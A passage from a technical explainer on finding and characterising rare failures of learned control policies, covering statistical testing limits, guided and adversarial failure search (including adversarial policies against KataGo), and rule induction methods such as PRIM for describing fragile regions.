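The runs needed per region grow slowly, so most of the cost comes from the number of regions.

Recent robotics papers give similar advice for a single region. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, estimates an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way after 10 runs when the success rate is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 runs for conclusions about a single task. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, also gives about 100 real runs for an uncertainty of 10 points. These figures are lower than the 185 runs from Hoeffding's inequality because they rely on approximations, while the inequality holds for any success rate and any number of runs.

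A policy that succeeds in every run of a small test may still fail often. In *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a table of 95% intervals shows that ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of 72%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* quotes another robotics team's warning that many papers in the field may be "measuring statistical noise".

Stratified testing also depends on where the tester draws the boundaries between regions. If all nights form one region, 185 runs there measure its 90.1% success rate only to within 10 points, so the tester couldn't tell that rate apart from 99%.

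Testers can also adjust how they allocate runs as results come in. *TS-Neyman* (2026) does this to estimate an average error, building on Neyman allocation, a classical rule that assigns runs in proportion to a region's mass times the standard deviation of its outcomes. For the rainy-night policy, the rule would assign about 3% of runs to rainy nights instead of 1%. If the policy always failed there, the standard deviation would be zero and the rule would assign rainy nights no runs. This works for estimating an average, because more runs in a region with a known result add nothing, but it's a poor way to look for fragile regions.

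### Why no test covers every possible region

Without further assumptions, random testing can't give a useful guarantee that covers every region above a certain size, including regions that nobody has thought of.

Suppose a policy fails in 2% of 10,000 runs. It might have a 2% chance of failing under every condition, or it might always fail under 2% of conditions, scattered so finely among the others that no pattern is visible. Because factors such as friction and position vary continuously, no exact condition comes up twice, so the test results would look the same either way. A guarantee for every set of conditions with a total probability of 2% therefore has to allow for a set in which the policy always fails.

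By the same reasoning, if the average failure rate is $p$, no guarantee for every region of mass $w$ can be better than $p/w$. The table for 2,000 clean runs gives this bound with $p$ set to 0.15%. More runs can lower the value used for $p$, but no analysis of the same runs can avoid dividing by $w$.

Statisticians have proved closely related results about prediction. Conformal prediction turns a model's prediction into a set of possible outcomes, such as a range for how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. It guarantees that the set contains the true outcome in, say, 95% of cases on average, whatever the distribution of the data. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that this guarantee could hold even if the predictions were wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough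 for older patients.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves that no useful method can guarantee prediction sets that contain the outcome 95% of the time at every single condition. The proof takes a group of conditions so unlikely that the data will almost certainly contain none of them, then changes what happens there. The method almost always receives the same data, so it produces the same prediction sets. To be right after any such change, its sets for those conditions must already have included nearly every possible outcome. The same argument applies to other unlikely groups of conditions, so the sets must be that broad almost everywhere. When the outcome is a number, the prediction intervals are usually infinitely long, and when it is success or failure, each of the two must be in the set at least 95% of the time.

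Barber and colleagues asked whether it helps to require 95% accuracy only for groups above some minimum size, and proved that it barely does. If the minimum is 10% of the population, the obvious solution is to require 99.5% accuracy overall, because even if all the errors fell in one group of that size, its error rate would be 5%. Solutions of this kind make the prediction sets much wider, but no method can do essentially better.

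Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves a similar result for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, which includes the success rate $s(x)$. The theorem covers any method whose 95% intervals for $s(x)$ are valid on average over conditions, for every possible distribution. Even if the true success rate is the same everywhere, these intervals have a minimum average width:

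| True success rate under every condition | Minimum average width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95 points |
| 90% | 75 points |
| 99% | 10 points |

More data doesn't narrow these intervals. The interval for a 99% success rate can be fairly narrow only because the method may be wrong for 5% of conditions, which could include an entire fragile region with 1% of the probability mass.

These results don't apply if the same conditions can come up repeatedly. Liao and colleagues' robot tests had at most 1,089 combinations of settings, so a tester could measure each one separately, though estimating all of them to within 10 percentage points would take about 583,000 runs.

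Another option is to assume that the success rate changes smoothly, so that each run also gives information about nearby conditions. Barber gives the standard rate at which the error then shrinks. Under a common smoothness assumption, halving the error takes about 32 times as much data with three factors and about 4,096 times as much with ten. Assuming smoothness can also be misleading near a threshold, like the one for the cup's position in *WorldFailBench*.

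### Guarantees for regions named in advance

The impossibility results depend on allowing every possible set of conditions. If the tester chooses a limited family of these sets in advance, useful guarantees are possible.

The simplest family is a list of categories that don't overlap. Vovk tested a spam filter that was meant to make errors 5% of the time. Averaged over eight repetitions, it made errors on 3.6% of ordinary email and 9.1% of spam. Calibrating it separately for each category brought these rates to 5.1% and 5.2%. Vovk advises having at least about 100 examples in a typical category.

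Real conditions often belong to several groups at once, such as "rain", "night" and "near a school". Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, extend the guarantee to any finite list of overlapping groups. With $K$ groups and $n$ examples, the coverage in a group $G$, meaning how often the prediction set contains the true outcome, is at least the target and exceeds it by at most

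$$\frac{K}{(n+1)\,P(G)}.$$

With 20 groups and 10,000 examples, coverage exceeds the target by at most 2 percentage points for a group with 10% of the probability mass, and by at most 20 points for a group with 1%. With a 90% target, the method could therefore return sets that include every outcome for the smaller group and still meet the guarantee. A randomised version reaches the target exactly. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that the method's prediction sets were much larger than necessary in practice. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to partial group membership and to groups defined partly by the outcome.

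A coverage guarantee doesn't mean that the policy works, because a prediction of "success or failure" is always correct. An operator could use such a prediction as a warning that the outcome is uncertain, but it doesn't make success more likely.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a method for computing a lower limit on a model's performance in each group. All the limits hold simultaneously at a chosen confidence level. The method repeatedly resamples the test data to measure how much the groups' results vary, then uses that variation to set a margin for each group, with wider margins for smaller groups. It works with almost any measure of performance, so someone testing a robot could use its success rate.

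One example used 4,000 data points spread along a line from 0 to 5 to check how often a model's 90% prediction intervals contained the true value. The check included 1,275 overlapping stretches of the line. With 95% confidence, the intervals contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every stretch of length 1 and at least 83.0% of the time in every stretch of length 2.

In another experiment, the method identified 74% of the regions that met the standard when it had 1,600 data points, but only 15% when it had 100. The guarantee is also exact only for large samples. With 100 points, limits meant to hold simultaneously 90% of the time did so in 84% of trials.

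The family of regions can be infinite, as long as it isn't too flexible. Statisticians measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points from which the family can pick out every subset. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2, because an interval can pick out either, both or neither of two points, but can't pick out the outer two of three points without the middle one. For regions bounded by a single flat surface, the VC dimension is one more than the number of factors.

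Barber and colleagues show that prediction sets can be nearly as narrow as possible when the VC dimension of the family of regions is far below $\delta n/(\ln n)^2$, where $n$ is the number of runs and $\delta$ is the smallest mass the guarantee covers. For 2,000 runs and regions with 1% of the mass, this expression is 0.35, so even the simplest families are too flexible for the theorem to help. With a million runs, it is about 52.

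Finding the worst region in a family can also take too much computation, even with plenty of data. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) proves that this kind of search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which researchers believe is intractable in the worst case even for some simple families.

### "Probably approximately safe" guarantees

Some methods use sampled runs, called scenarios, to derive safety guarantees for a learned policy. The guarantee is usually that, with high confidence, the probability of breaking a constraint is below some limit. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) combines this approach with further training.

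One method runs the policy many times and records which runs break the constraint. It then compresses the observed states into a simpler representation and draws two boundaries, one strict and one looser, around the states that seem safe. States between the boundaries are uncertain, so the method gives the policy more training from starting points likely to lead to them. Finally, it samples new runs and recalculates the limits on the probability that the policy breaks the constraint.

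Prashant and Easwaran tested this on a simulated four-legged robot and on a cart that balances a pole, with 1,000 runs and a 0.1% chance that the guarantee is wrong. The extra training lowered the upper limit on the violation probability from 41% to 18% for the robot and from 48% to 15% for the cart. When they used ordinary training instead, the limits were 45% and 43%. The improvement is large, but even a 15% limit is far too high for most safety constraints.

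The formula for these limits also seems too optimistic. With no violations and a boundary described by a single parameter, it gives a limit of zero after any number of runs. The theorem it comes from gives about 0.7% after 1,000 runs.

The guarantee applies only to the average over sampled runs, so a limit of 15% would allow the policy to break the constraint every time in a region with 15% of the probability mass. The boundaries separate safer states from less safe ones, but the method doesn't calculate a limit for rain, darkness or any other describable condition.

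The guarantee also assumes that runs in deployment follow the same distribution as the sampled runs, and that every starting state is safe. Prashant and Easwaran suggest that developers can remove a starting state from the set used in training if it turns out to be unsafe. If the starting state includes the floor's friction, this could remove icy floors from the calculation even though the robot still has to walk on them. A tester who wants a limit for icy floors has to sample enough runs on them and calculate the limit from those runs.

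## How can failures be found when random testing finds none?

Random testing usually misses rare failures because nearly every run uses conditions that the policy handles well. Failure search instead chooses test conditions adaptively, using hints about where the policy might be weak. These hints can come from weaker versions of the policy, near misses in a simulator, or an opponent trained to beat the policy.

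### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Uesato and colleagues studied a simulated humanoid that fell so rarely that 300,000 test episodes, as many as it had trained for, would produce only about three falls, too few to learn from. Earlier versions of the same policy fell far more often, and the training records included each episode's starting condition and outcome. They trained a network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. For the finished policy, the network gives an estimate $f(x)$ of the failure probability under each condition $x$.

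The search draws a batch of conditions from the operating distribution and runs the policy only under the one with the highest $f(x)$. It repeats this with new batches until the policy fails. Running the network takes almost no time compared with running the policy. Always testing the condition with the highest $f(x)$ overall would be riskier, because the network may be wrong about it.

| Median episodes until a failure | Random testing | Guided search | Reduction |
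|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Simulated humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The values are medians over five policies for each task. The reductions are also medians, so they differ slightly from the ratios of the other columns. For the humanoid, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network.

The method assumes that weaker versions of the policy fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a failure probability of the form $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ depends only on the condition $x$ and $h$ only on the policy version $\theta$. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, it supplies examples for learning $g$ 1,000 times as fast. Errors in $h$ don't affect the ranking of conditions, because they change every condition's estimate by the same factor.

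Shortcuts may break this assumption. An untrained mouse that wanders through a maze at random misses the cheese wherever it is, while a mouse that has learned to run to the corner misses it mainly when the cheese is elsewhere. A predictor trained mostly on data from the untrained mouse could easily overlook this difference.

### Estimating risk from a biased sample

A search that looks for trouble finds more failures than the policy has in normal use, so the raw share of failed runs overstates the risk. Importance sampling corrects this by giving each failure a weight. If the search draws condition $x$ with probability $q(x)$, the estimated average failure rate after $n$ runs is

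$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 otherwise. A failure under a condition that the search tests ten times too often counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is right on average for any $q$ that gives some chance to every condition where the policy can fail.

The choice of $q$ still affects the variance of the estimate, which is smallest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, if $f$ is the true failure probability. Without the square root, the search would test reliable conditions so rarely that an occasional failure there would get a huge weight.

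The policy that struggles on rainy nights fails in 90% of rainy-night runs and 1% of other runs. The square roots of these rates are 0.95 and 0.1, so the best $q$ puts 8.7% of runs on rainy nights instead of 1%. Each rainy-night failure then counts as 0.11 failures, and any other failure counts as 1.08.

In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, estimating the car's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability took 750 runs with guided testing and 11,000 with random testing. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 runs with guided testing and 510,000 with random testing. They also used guided testing to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid. By the end, random testing had found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The version chosen with guided testing was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with random testing.

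A bad predictor can make the estimate misleading. Suppose the network wrongly gives rainy nights a failure probability of 0.01%. The search would test them in only 0.1% of runs, a tenth of their natural share. In 500 runs, it has a 60% chance of never trying a rainy night, in which case the estimate would be near 1% instead of the true 1.9%. The formula is still right on average over many sets of runs, because a failure on a rainy night would count about ten times, but a tester usually has only one set. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the search, which at most doubles the number of runs.

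### Training an adversary

Some failures depend on what happens during a run, such as a sensor error that changes from moment to moment. A condition is then a whole sequence of disturbances, and the number of possible sequences is enormous. Adaptive stress testing trains a second policy, the adversary, to choose a disturbance $a_t$ at each time step $t$. For a driving policy, a typical reward for the adversary is

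$$\begin{cases} \log p(a_t) & \text{at each step during the run,}\\ 0 & \text{if the run ends in a collision,}\\ -\alpha - k\,d_{\min} & \text{if it ends without one.}\end{cases}$$

Here $p(a_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance, $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance between the car and another vehicle, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so among the sequences that cause a collision, the most likely one gives the adversary the highest reward. The distance penalty gives a near miss a higher reward than an uneventful run, so the adversary can improve before it has caused a collision.

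*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) tested a ship's collision-avoidance system in this way. The adversary steered two other ships by choosing up to five waypoints for each. It was rewarded for courses that would intercept the ship under test and penalised for abrupt turns. After training on 100 traffic cases, it caused a collision in 68 of them. An earlier version of the method with a single hostile ship had produced only near misses.

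This result shows that the avoidance system can fail against smooth, plausible-looking courses. It gives little information about the risk in ordinary traffic, where other ships aren't steered to cause a collision.

### Sampling failures with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into new examples that resemble its training data. Diffusion-based failure sampling uses such a model to generate disturbances that are increasingly dangerous:

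1. Draw random disturbance sequences and run the policy under each.
2. Score each run by how close it came to a collision.
3. Keep the most dangerous runs, for example the worst 30%, and retrain the diffusion model on their disturbances.
4. Generate new sequences from the model and repeat.

If each round exactly reproduced the worst 30% of the previous round, six rounds would reach the worst 0.07% of sequences. The model learns a distribution of dangerous sequences, so it can in principle produce several kinds of failure.

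Subset simulation uses similar stages to estimate how likely a failure is. It might first estimate how often a car comes within ten metres of another, then how often those runs come within five, and so on down to a collision. If there are four stages, each with a probability of 10%, the failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000, but the tester never has to estimate a probability below 10% directly. The difficult part is generating enough realistic runs at each stage. In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), practitioners at a car manufacturer say they already use similar techniques but find them hard to apply to scenarios with many factors.

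### A commercial truck planner

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied adversarial and diffusion-based search to a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. Earlier researchers had mostly tried these methods on simple driving models. Several members of the team work at Torc Robotics, which develops such trucks and supported the study.

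In their simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane on a highway while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The noise grows with distance. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the error along the road has a standard deviation of 2 metres. The researchers set the noise as an upper limit for a sensor's errors, so they didn't have to measure those of a real sensor.

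A simple driving model crashed in 40.1% of random tests. The commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 tests, but its collision rate under this noise could still be as high as about 0.15%.

| | Random testing | Adversary | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the noise | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
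| Average severity (squared impact speed) | – | 165 | 115 |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.02 | $0.52 |

Both searches had already used 1,000 training runs, so each needed 1,300 runs in total. That is still fewer than the 2,000 random tests.

The adversary caused collisions far more often, but with much less likely noise. Its typical noise sequence was less likely by a factor of roughly $10^{600}$ (a difference of about 1,380 in log-probability). Part of this gap may come from the noise model, which treats errors at successive moments as independent, so a steady offset, such as a miscalibrated sensor might produce, counts as a long series of coincidences. The diffusion model's sequences were about as likely as those in random testing, but its collisions could still be rare if very few of the equally likely sequences cause one.

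Testers can partly control this trade-off through the reward. When Warner and colleagues lowered the penalty $\alpha$ for a run without a collision from 10,000 to 500, the adversary's collision rate during training fell from 96% to 45%, but its noise became more likely.

The methods also differed in the variety of failures they found. The adversary mostly repeated one pattern, a problem known as mode collapse. That pattern wasn't limited to one exact scenario, since it caused a collision in all 100 runs when the other vehicle cut in five metres closer, and in all 100 when it cut in five metres further away. Warner and colleagues report that the diffusion model found more diverse failures, but it produced only nine collisions in the 300 runs, which is a small sample for the comparison.

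They classify four of the nine as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it can, and attribute the other five to the planner. But the required braking exceeded the limit on average only 0.23 seconds before impact, so an earlier reaction might have prevented some of the four. Critical-Configuration Testing, one of the methods that Song and colleagues review, addresses this problem before testing by using braking distance and acceleration to calculate the hardest situations that a vehicle can still handle. It then tests the policy in those situations.

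To see what the failures had in common, Warner and colleagues applied principal component analysis to 300 of the adversary's collisions. This technique finds a few patterns that, combined in different amounts, account for most of the differences between sequences. They grouped the patterns into three clusters and converted each one back into a noise sequence. These sequences caused collisions in every scenario the researchers tried.

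The first three components explained only 40% of the variation in the errors along the road, so the clusters don't capture everything. The reconstructed sequences also included a sideways error just before impact that wasn't needed for the collision and came from how the adversary maximized its reward. A cluster of failures can therefore reflect the search method as well as the truck's weaknesses.

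### Why the score matters

When a failure requires both a rare situation and a rare course of events, the two probabilities multiply. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* that even a perfect model of how events unfold in each situation doesn't reduce the number of random runs needed.

They propose reweighting situations and events together. If $p(z)$ is the original probability of a complete scenario $z$ and $S(z)$ is a score for how dangerous it looks, the search samples from

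$$p_\beta(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\beta S(z)}}{Z(\beta)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance and $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose failures make up 0.01% of scenarios and have a score of 1, while all other scenarios have a score of 0. With $\beta = 5$, failures make up 1.5% of the samples, and with $\beta = 10$, they make up 69%.

Khandait and colleagues prove that guidance raises the failure rate only when failures tend to score higher than other scenarios. If the scores in the example were reversed, guidance with $\beta = 10$ would reduce failures to about one in 220 million. A tester using that search would find no failures and might conclude that the policy was safe.

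The distance to the nearest vehicle is a sensible score to use when searching for collisions, but it doesn't help find a truck that runs a red light on an empty road. Many other constraints, such as a ban on payments without approval, have no obvious near miss to measure. For these, testers may need a predictor trained on the failures of weaker policies.

### Looking for different failures

A search that has found one way to make a policy fail can usually get the same reward by repeating that failure. Testers who want to know where a policy is fragile need methods that spread their runs across a wider range of conditions.

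Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far. For each condition $x$, the model predicts a success rate $\mu(x)$ with uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. A common rule is to test next the condition with the lowest $\mu(x) - 2\sigma(x)$, where the policy could plausibly do worst. Some runs go to unexplored conditions because their uncertainty is high.

Level-set estimation uses the same kind of model to find the edge of the fragile region. With a performance floor $s_{\min}$, one rule is to test where $2\sigma(x) - |\mu(x) - s_{\min}|$ is highest. The two rules can lead to different tests, as in this invented example with a floor of 90%:

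| Condition | Predicted success | Uncertainty (points) | $\mu - 2\sigma$ | $2\sigma - \lvert\mu - s_{\min}\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy floor | 20% | 5 | 10 | −60 |
| Wet floor | 85% | 10 | 65 | 15 |
| Dry floor | 97% | 3 | 91 | −1 |

Bayesian optimisation tests the icy floor again because the policy does worst there, while level-set estimation tests the wet floor because it is least clear whether the policy fails there. More runs on ice would show only how severe a known failure is, so level-set estimation is better suited to mapping the region where the policy fails. Both methods usually assume that success changes smoothly between conditions, and they become much harder to use as the number of factors grows.

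Quality-diversity search keeps an archive with one slot for each kind of situation, such as each combination of weather and traffic. It makes random changes to the stored cases and runs the policy on the results. A new case replaces the one in its slot only if the policy does worse on it. Since cases are compared only within a slot, a severe failure in fog can't replace a milder one in rain. The tester has to choose what defines a slot, and the search won't separate failures that differ only in other ways.

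*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a quality-diversity method that looks for situations where a policy does badly against other players. It requires no training and works with any type of policy. Song and colleagues describe related methods for driving. AutoFuzz trains a network to select changes that are likely to cause new kinds of traffic violation. OSG searches several regions in parallel and lets the tester set how risky the scenarios should be.

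### Beating superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides the clearest evidence that a policy can be excellent on average and still lose almost every time under particular conditions. Two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program when the experiments began, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far better than any human in ordinary games.

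Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat KataGo. Each opponent played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from the opponent's own moves. When planning ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the opponent improved, because an opponent that always loses learns little. Like the failure predictor, this method used weaker versions of the policy to find a weakness in the final one.

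The first successful opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a new opponent, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Training this opponent took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

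The opponent was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo only by steering games into positions that KataGo misjudged. These positions had presumably been too rare or too harmless in self-play for KataGo to learn about them, but an opponent that exploits the weakness can create them in almost every game. The fragile mass therefore depends on the policy's opponent, and a figure measured against ordinary opponents doesn't apply to hostile ones.

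KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from ring positions. The updated program never lost to the original adversary. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained that adversary further against the updated program, and the adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The further training used 8% as much computing as the defence.

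They also tried two other defences, but new attackers beat both. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which is built to recognise local patterns, with a transformer, which can more easily relate distant parts of the board.

| Program | How the new attacker won | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
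|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added, December 2023 | Captured a ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions added, December 2023 | Exploited two "gifted" stones | 512 | 91% |
| More positions added, May 2024 | Captured a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Captured a ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Captured an elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
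| Transformer | Captured a ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the experiments by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the ring attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version dropped from 65% to 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. After nine rounds of attack and defence, the attacker that used elongated rings won only 4% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions. But each defence worked better against attacks KataGo had trained on than against new variants, even when a human player would hardly notice the difference.

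In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that attackers tend to settle on one variant because an attacker that has found a ring position that works gains little by searching the huge number of others. This is the same problem as the truck adversary's mode collapse, and it makes defence harder because each round of training gives the program only a few examples of its weakness.

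The latest follow-up, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, first posted in October 2024), combines convolutional and transformer layers in one network. Ju and colleagues started games from 24 openings that already contained a ring and played each opening 30 times against the adversary of Wang and colleagues. The combined network lost 23.91% of these games, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network. These results don't establish that the combined network can resist new attacks, because Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against it. The updated KataGo had also resisted the old adversary until Tseng and colleagues retrained that adversary.

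### When a search finds nothing

A failure found by search proves that the policy has a weakness if a better policy could have avoided the failure and the failure isn't specific to the simulator. It doesn't show how often the policy fails in use. For example, the adversary's 94.6% collision rate doesn't estimate the truck's collision rate on the road.

A search may find no failures because the search itself is poor. When Warner and colleagues tuned their truck adversary against a single planner, its collision rate was 96% with a learning rate of 0.0003 but only 3% with 0.001 or 0.00005. In the ship study, one adversary caused collisions in 68 of the 100 traffic cases, while another, trained with a different algorithm, caused them in only 54. So at least 14 of the cases that looked safe under the weaker adversary ended in a collision under the stronger one.

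Sitorus and colleagues describe a practice of treating a system as safe if a limited search finds no failure, although they acknowledge that such a search can't prove correctness. A tester who doesn't know which conditions the search covered can't use its result to put any limit on the failure rate.

A search that finds no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate if its coverage is known. Suppose that on every run, the search samples each condition with at least $b$ times its probability in the operating distribution. A policy with an average failure rate of $p$ then fails on each run with probability at least $bp$, so after $n$ runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about $3/(bn)$. For the predictor that wrongly rated rainy nights as safe, $b$ is about 0.1, so 2,000 runs without a failure give a limit of 1.5%, compared with 0.15% from random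 testing. For an adversary that keeps repeating one pattern, $b$ is close to zero, so the limit is useless.

A tester can guarantee some coverage by choosing some of the runs at random. If a quarter of 2,000 runs are random, $b$ is at least 0.25, and finding no failures puts an upper bound of 0.6% on the average failure rate, however badly the search chooses the other runs.

Research on driving systems has paid more attention to finding failures than to measuring coverage. Song and colleagues selected 17 papers on testing systems that learn to drive end to end, from sensor data to driving decisions. Sixteen were about generating dangerous scenarios, and one was about whether the testing was complete. The 21 practitioners who took part in the review considered most of the methods relevant, but had no agreed way to set a coverage target or to say what reaching it would prove about safety.

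## How are individual failures turned into a description of the fragile region?

A failure search produces a list of conditions under which the policy failed. Even with 300 entries, a developer can't tell from the list whether to avoid the next job, because that job will differ from all 300 in some detail. The developer needs a rule, such as "expect failures when the object is heavy and slippery", that also applies to untested conditions.

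Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, learn rules of this kind from passed and failed tests together. One of their systems was an aircraft autopilot that had to reach a set altitude within 500 seconds. The learned rule was that a test fails if the nose points at least 28 degrees down and the throttle stays at or below 0.1 for the first 300 seconds. According to the aircraft's handbook, a pilot needs a high throttle to climb and must not point the nose down. These tests therefore broke the conditions for climbing and showed no fault in the autopilot, though someone reading the failures one by one could easily have blamed it.

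### What makes a description useful

ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, use three criteria for a region $R$. Two of them have exact definitions:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{failures inside } R}{\text{all failures}}, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{\text{failures inside } R}{\text{all runs inside } R}.$$

*REDS* (2019) notes that machine-learning researchers call coverage "recall" and density "precision". The rules of Jodat and colleagues averaged 88% coverage and 72% density. The third criterion is simplicity, which has no agreed measure. Ter Horst and colleagues pass on the advice to use at most three or four regions, each described by two or three factors.

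Here are four possible rules for the policy that fails on rainy nights:

| Rule | Share of runs inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any condition | 100% | 100% | 1.9% |
| Rain or night | 19% | 57% | 5.7% |
| Rain | 10% | 52% | 9.9% |
| Rain and night | 1% | 48% | 90% |

Adding "and night" to "rain" lowers coverage by five percentage points and makes the density nine times as high. The remaining failures are spread evenly over the other conditions, so no rule could capture many of them without also including a great many successful runs. The rule's 48% coverage is therefore not a reason to reject it.

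Both measures depend on how the tester chose the runs. If half the runs in a failure search had been on rainy nights, the same rule would appear to cover 99% of failures. The tester can correct for this with importance-sampling weights.

An operator also has to be able to check the condition before the policy acts. Rain and darkness can be checked in advance, but friction often can't, because a simulator records it exactly while a robot may only detect it when an object slips. Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis to extract "eigenfailures" from truck collisions. These are patterns of sensor error during a run, so nobody can check for them before the trip, but an engineer can still use them to improve the sensor or the planner.

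### Peeling away the safe conditions

The patient rule induction method (PRIM; Friedman and Fisher, 1999) searches for a box, defined by a range for each factor. It starts with a box that contains every run and repeatedly cuts a slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest density of failures.

Suppose a robot arm lifts objects with every combination of four friction levels and four masses, ten times each. The table shows how many of the ten runs failed for each combination.

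| Mass | Friction 0.2 | Friction 0.4 | Friction 0.6 | Friction 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 kg | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 kg | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 kg | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 kg | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1 |

The arm fails in 46 of the 160 runs, a density of 29%. PRIM has four possible first cuts:

- Removing friction 0.2 leaves 22 failures in 120 runs (18%).
- Removing friction 0.8 leaves 45 in 120 (37.5%).
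- Removing the lightest objects leaves 44 in 120 (37%).
- Removing the heaviest leaves 24 in 120 (20%).

It removes friction 0.8 and compares the possible cuts again for the smaller box. The whole sequence is called the peeling trajectory:

| Box | Runs | Failures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 160 | 46 | 29% | 100% |
| Friction up to 0.6 | 120 | 45 | 37.5% | 98% |
| Friction up to 0.4 | 80 | 42 | 52.5% | 91% |
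| Friction up to 0.4, at least 0.5 kg | 60 | 40 | 67% | 87% |
| Friction up to 0.4, at least 1.0 kg | 40 | 36 | 90% | 78% |

One more cut along either factor would raise the density to 95% but lower the coverage to 41%, so most testers would probably stop at the last row. PRIM then tries adding slices back, in case an earlier cut removed too much. Here, putting back friction 0.6 would lower the density to 65%, so the box stays as it is. Each cut in this example removes a quarter or a third of the runs. In practice PRIM removes only about 5% or 10% at a time, so that a single bad cut has less effect.

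The box and the fragile region don't match exactly. If the floor is 90% success, the region may also include light objects at friction 0.2, where the arm failed in 5 of 20 runs. PRIM removed these cases because the failure rate was higher elsewhere. To find everything below the floor, a tester also has to check what PRIM removed.

Analysts at the RAND Corporation developed this use of PRIM in the 2000s and called it scenario discovery. They simulated a public plan under many possible futures and searched for the futures in which it failed. Bryant and Lempert, for example, studied a plan for the United States to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They varied nine factors, such as the price of biomass, and looked for unacceptably high costs. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the analysis on their 882 runs, 89 of which were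 of interest. PRIM found a box with a density of 100%, but it covered only 51% of the runs of interest and needed limits on six of the nine factors.

PRIM can choose poor cuts when some factors are categorical. It removes a thin slice of a continuous factor such as friction, but a whole category at a time, such as all runs with cylinders. The larger cut often raises the density more because it removes more runs. *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) gives an example with 110 runs, 30 of them of interest, in which the simplest criterion removes a category containing five of the 30. Dividing the rise in density by the number of runs removed avoids this. In a model of the European energy system with 46 factors of mixed types, the revised criterion gave better coverage and density. Robot tests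 also mix types, such as object shape and lighting level.

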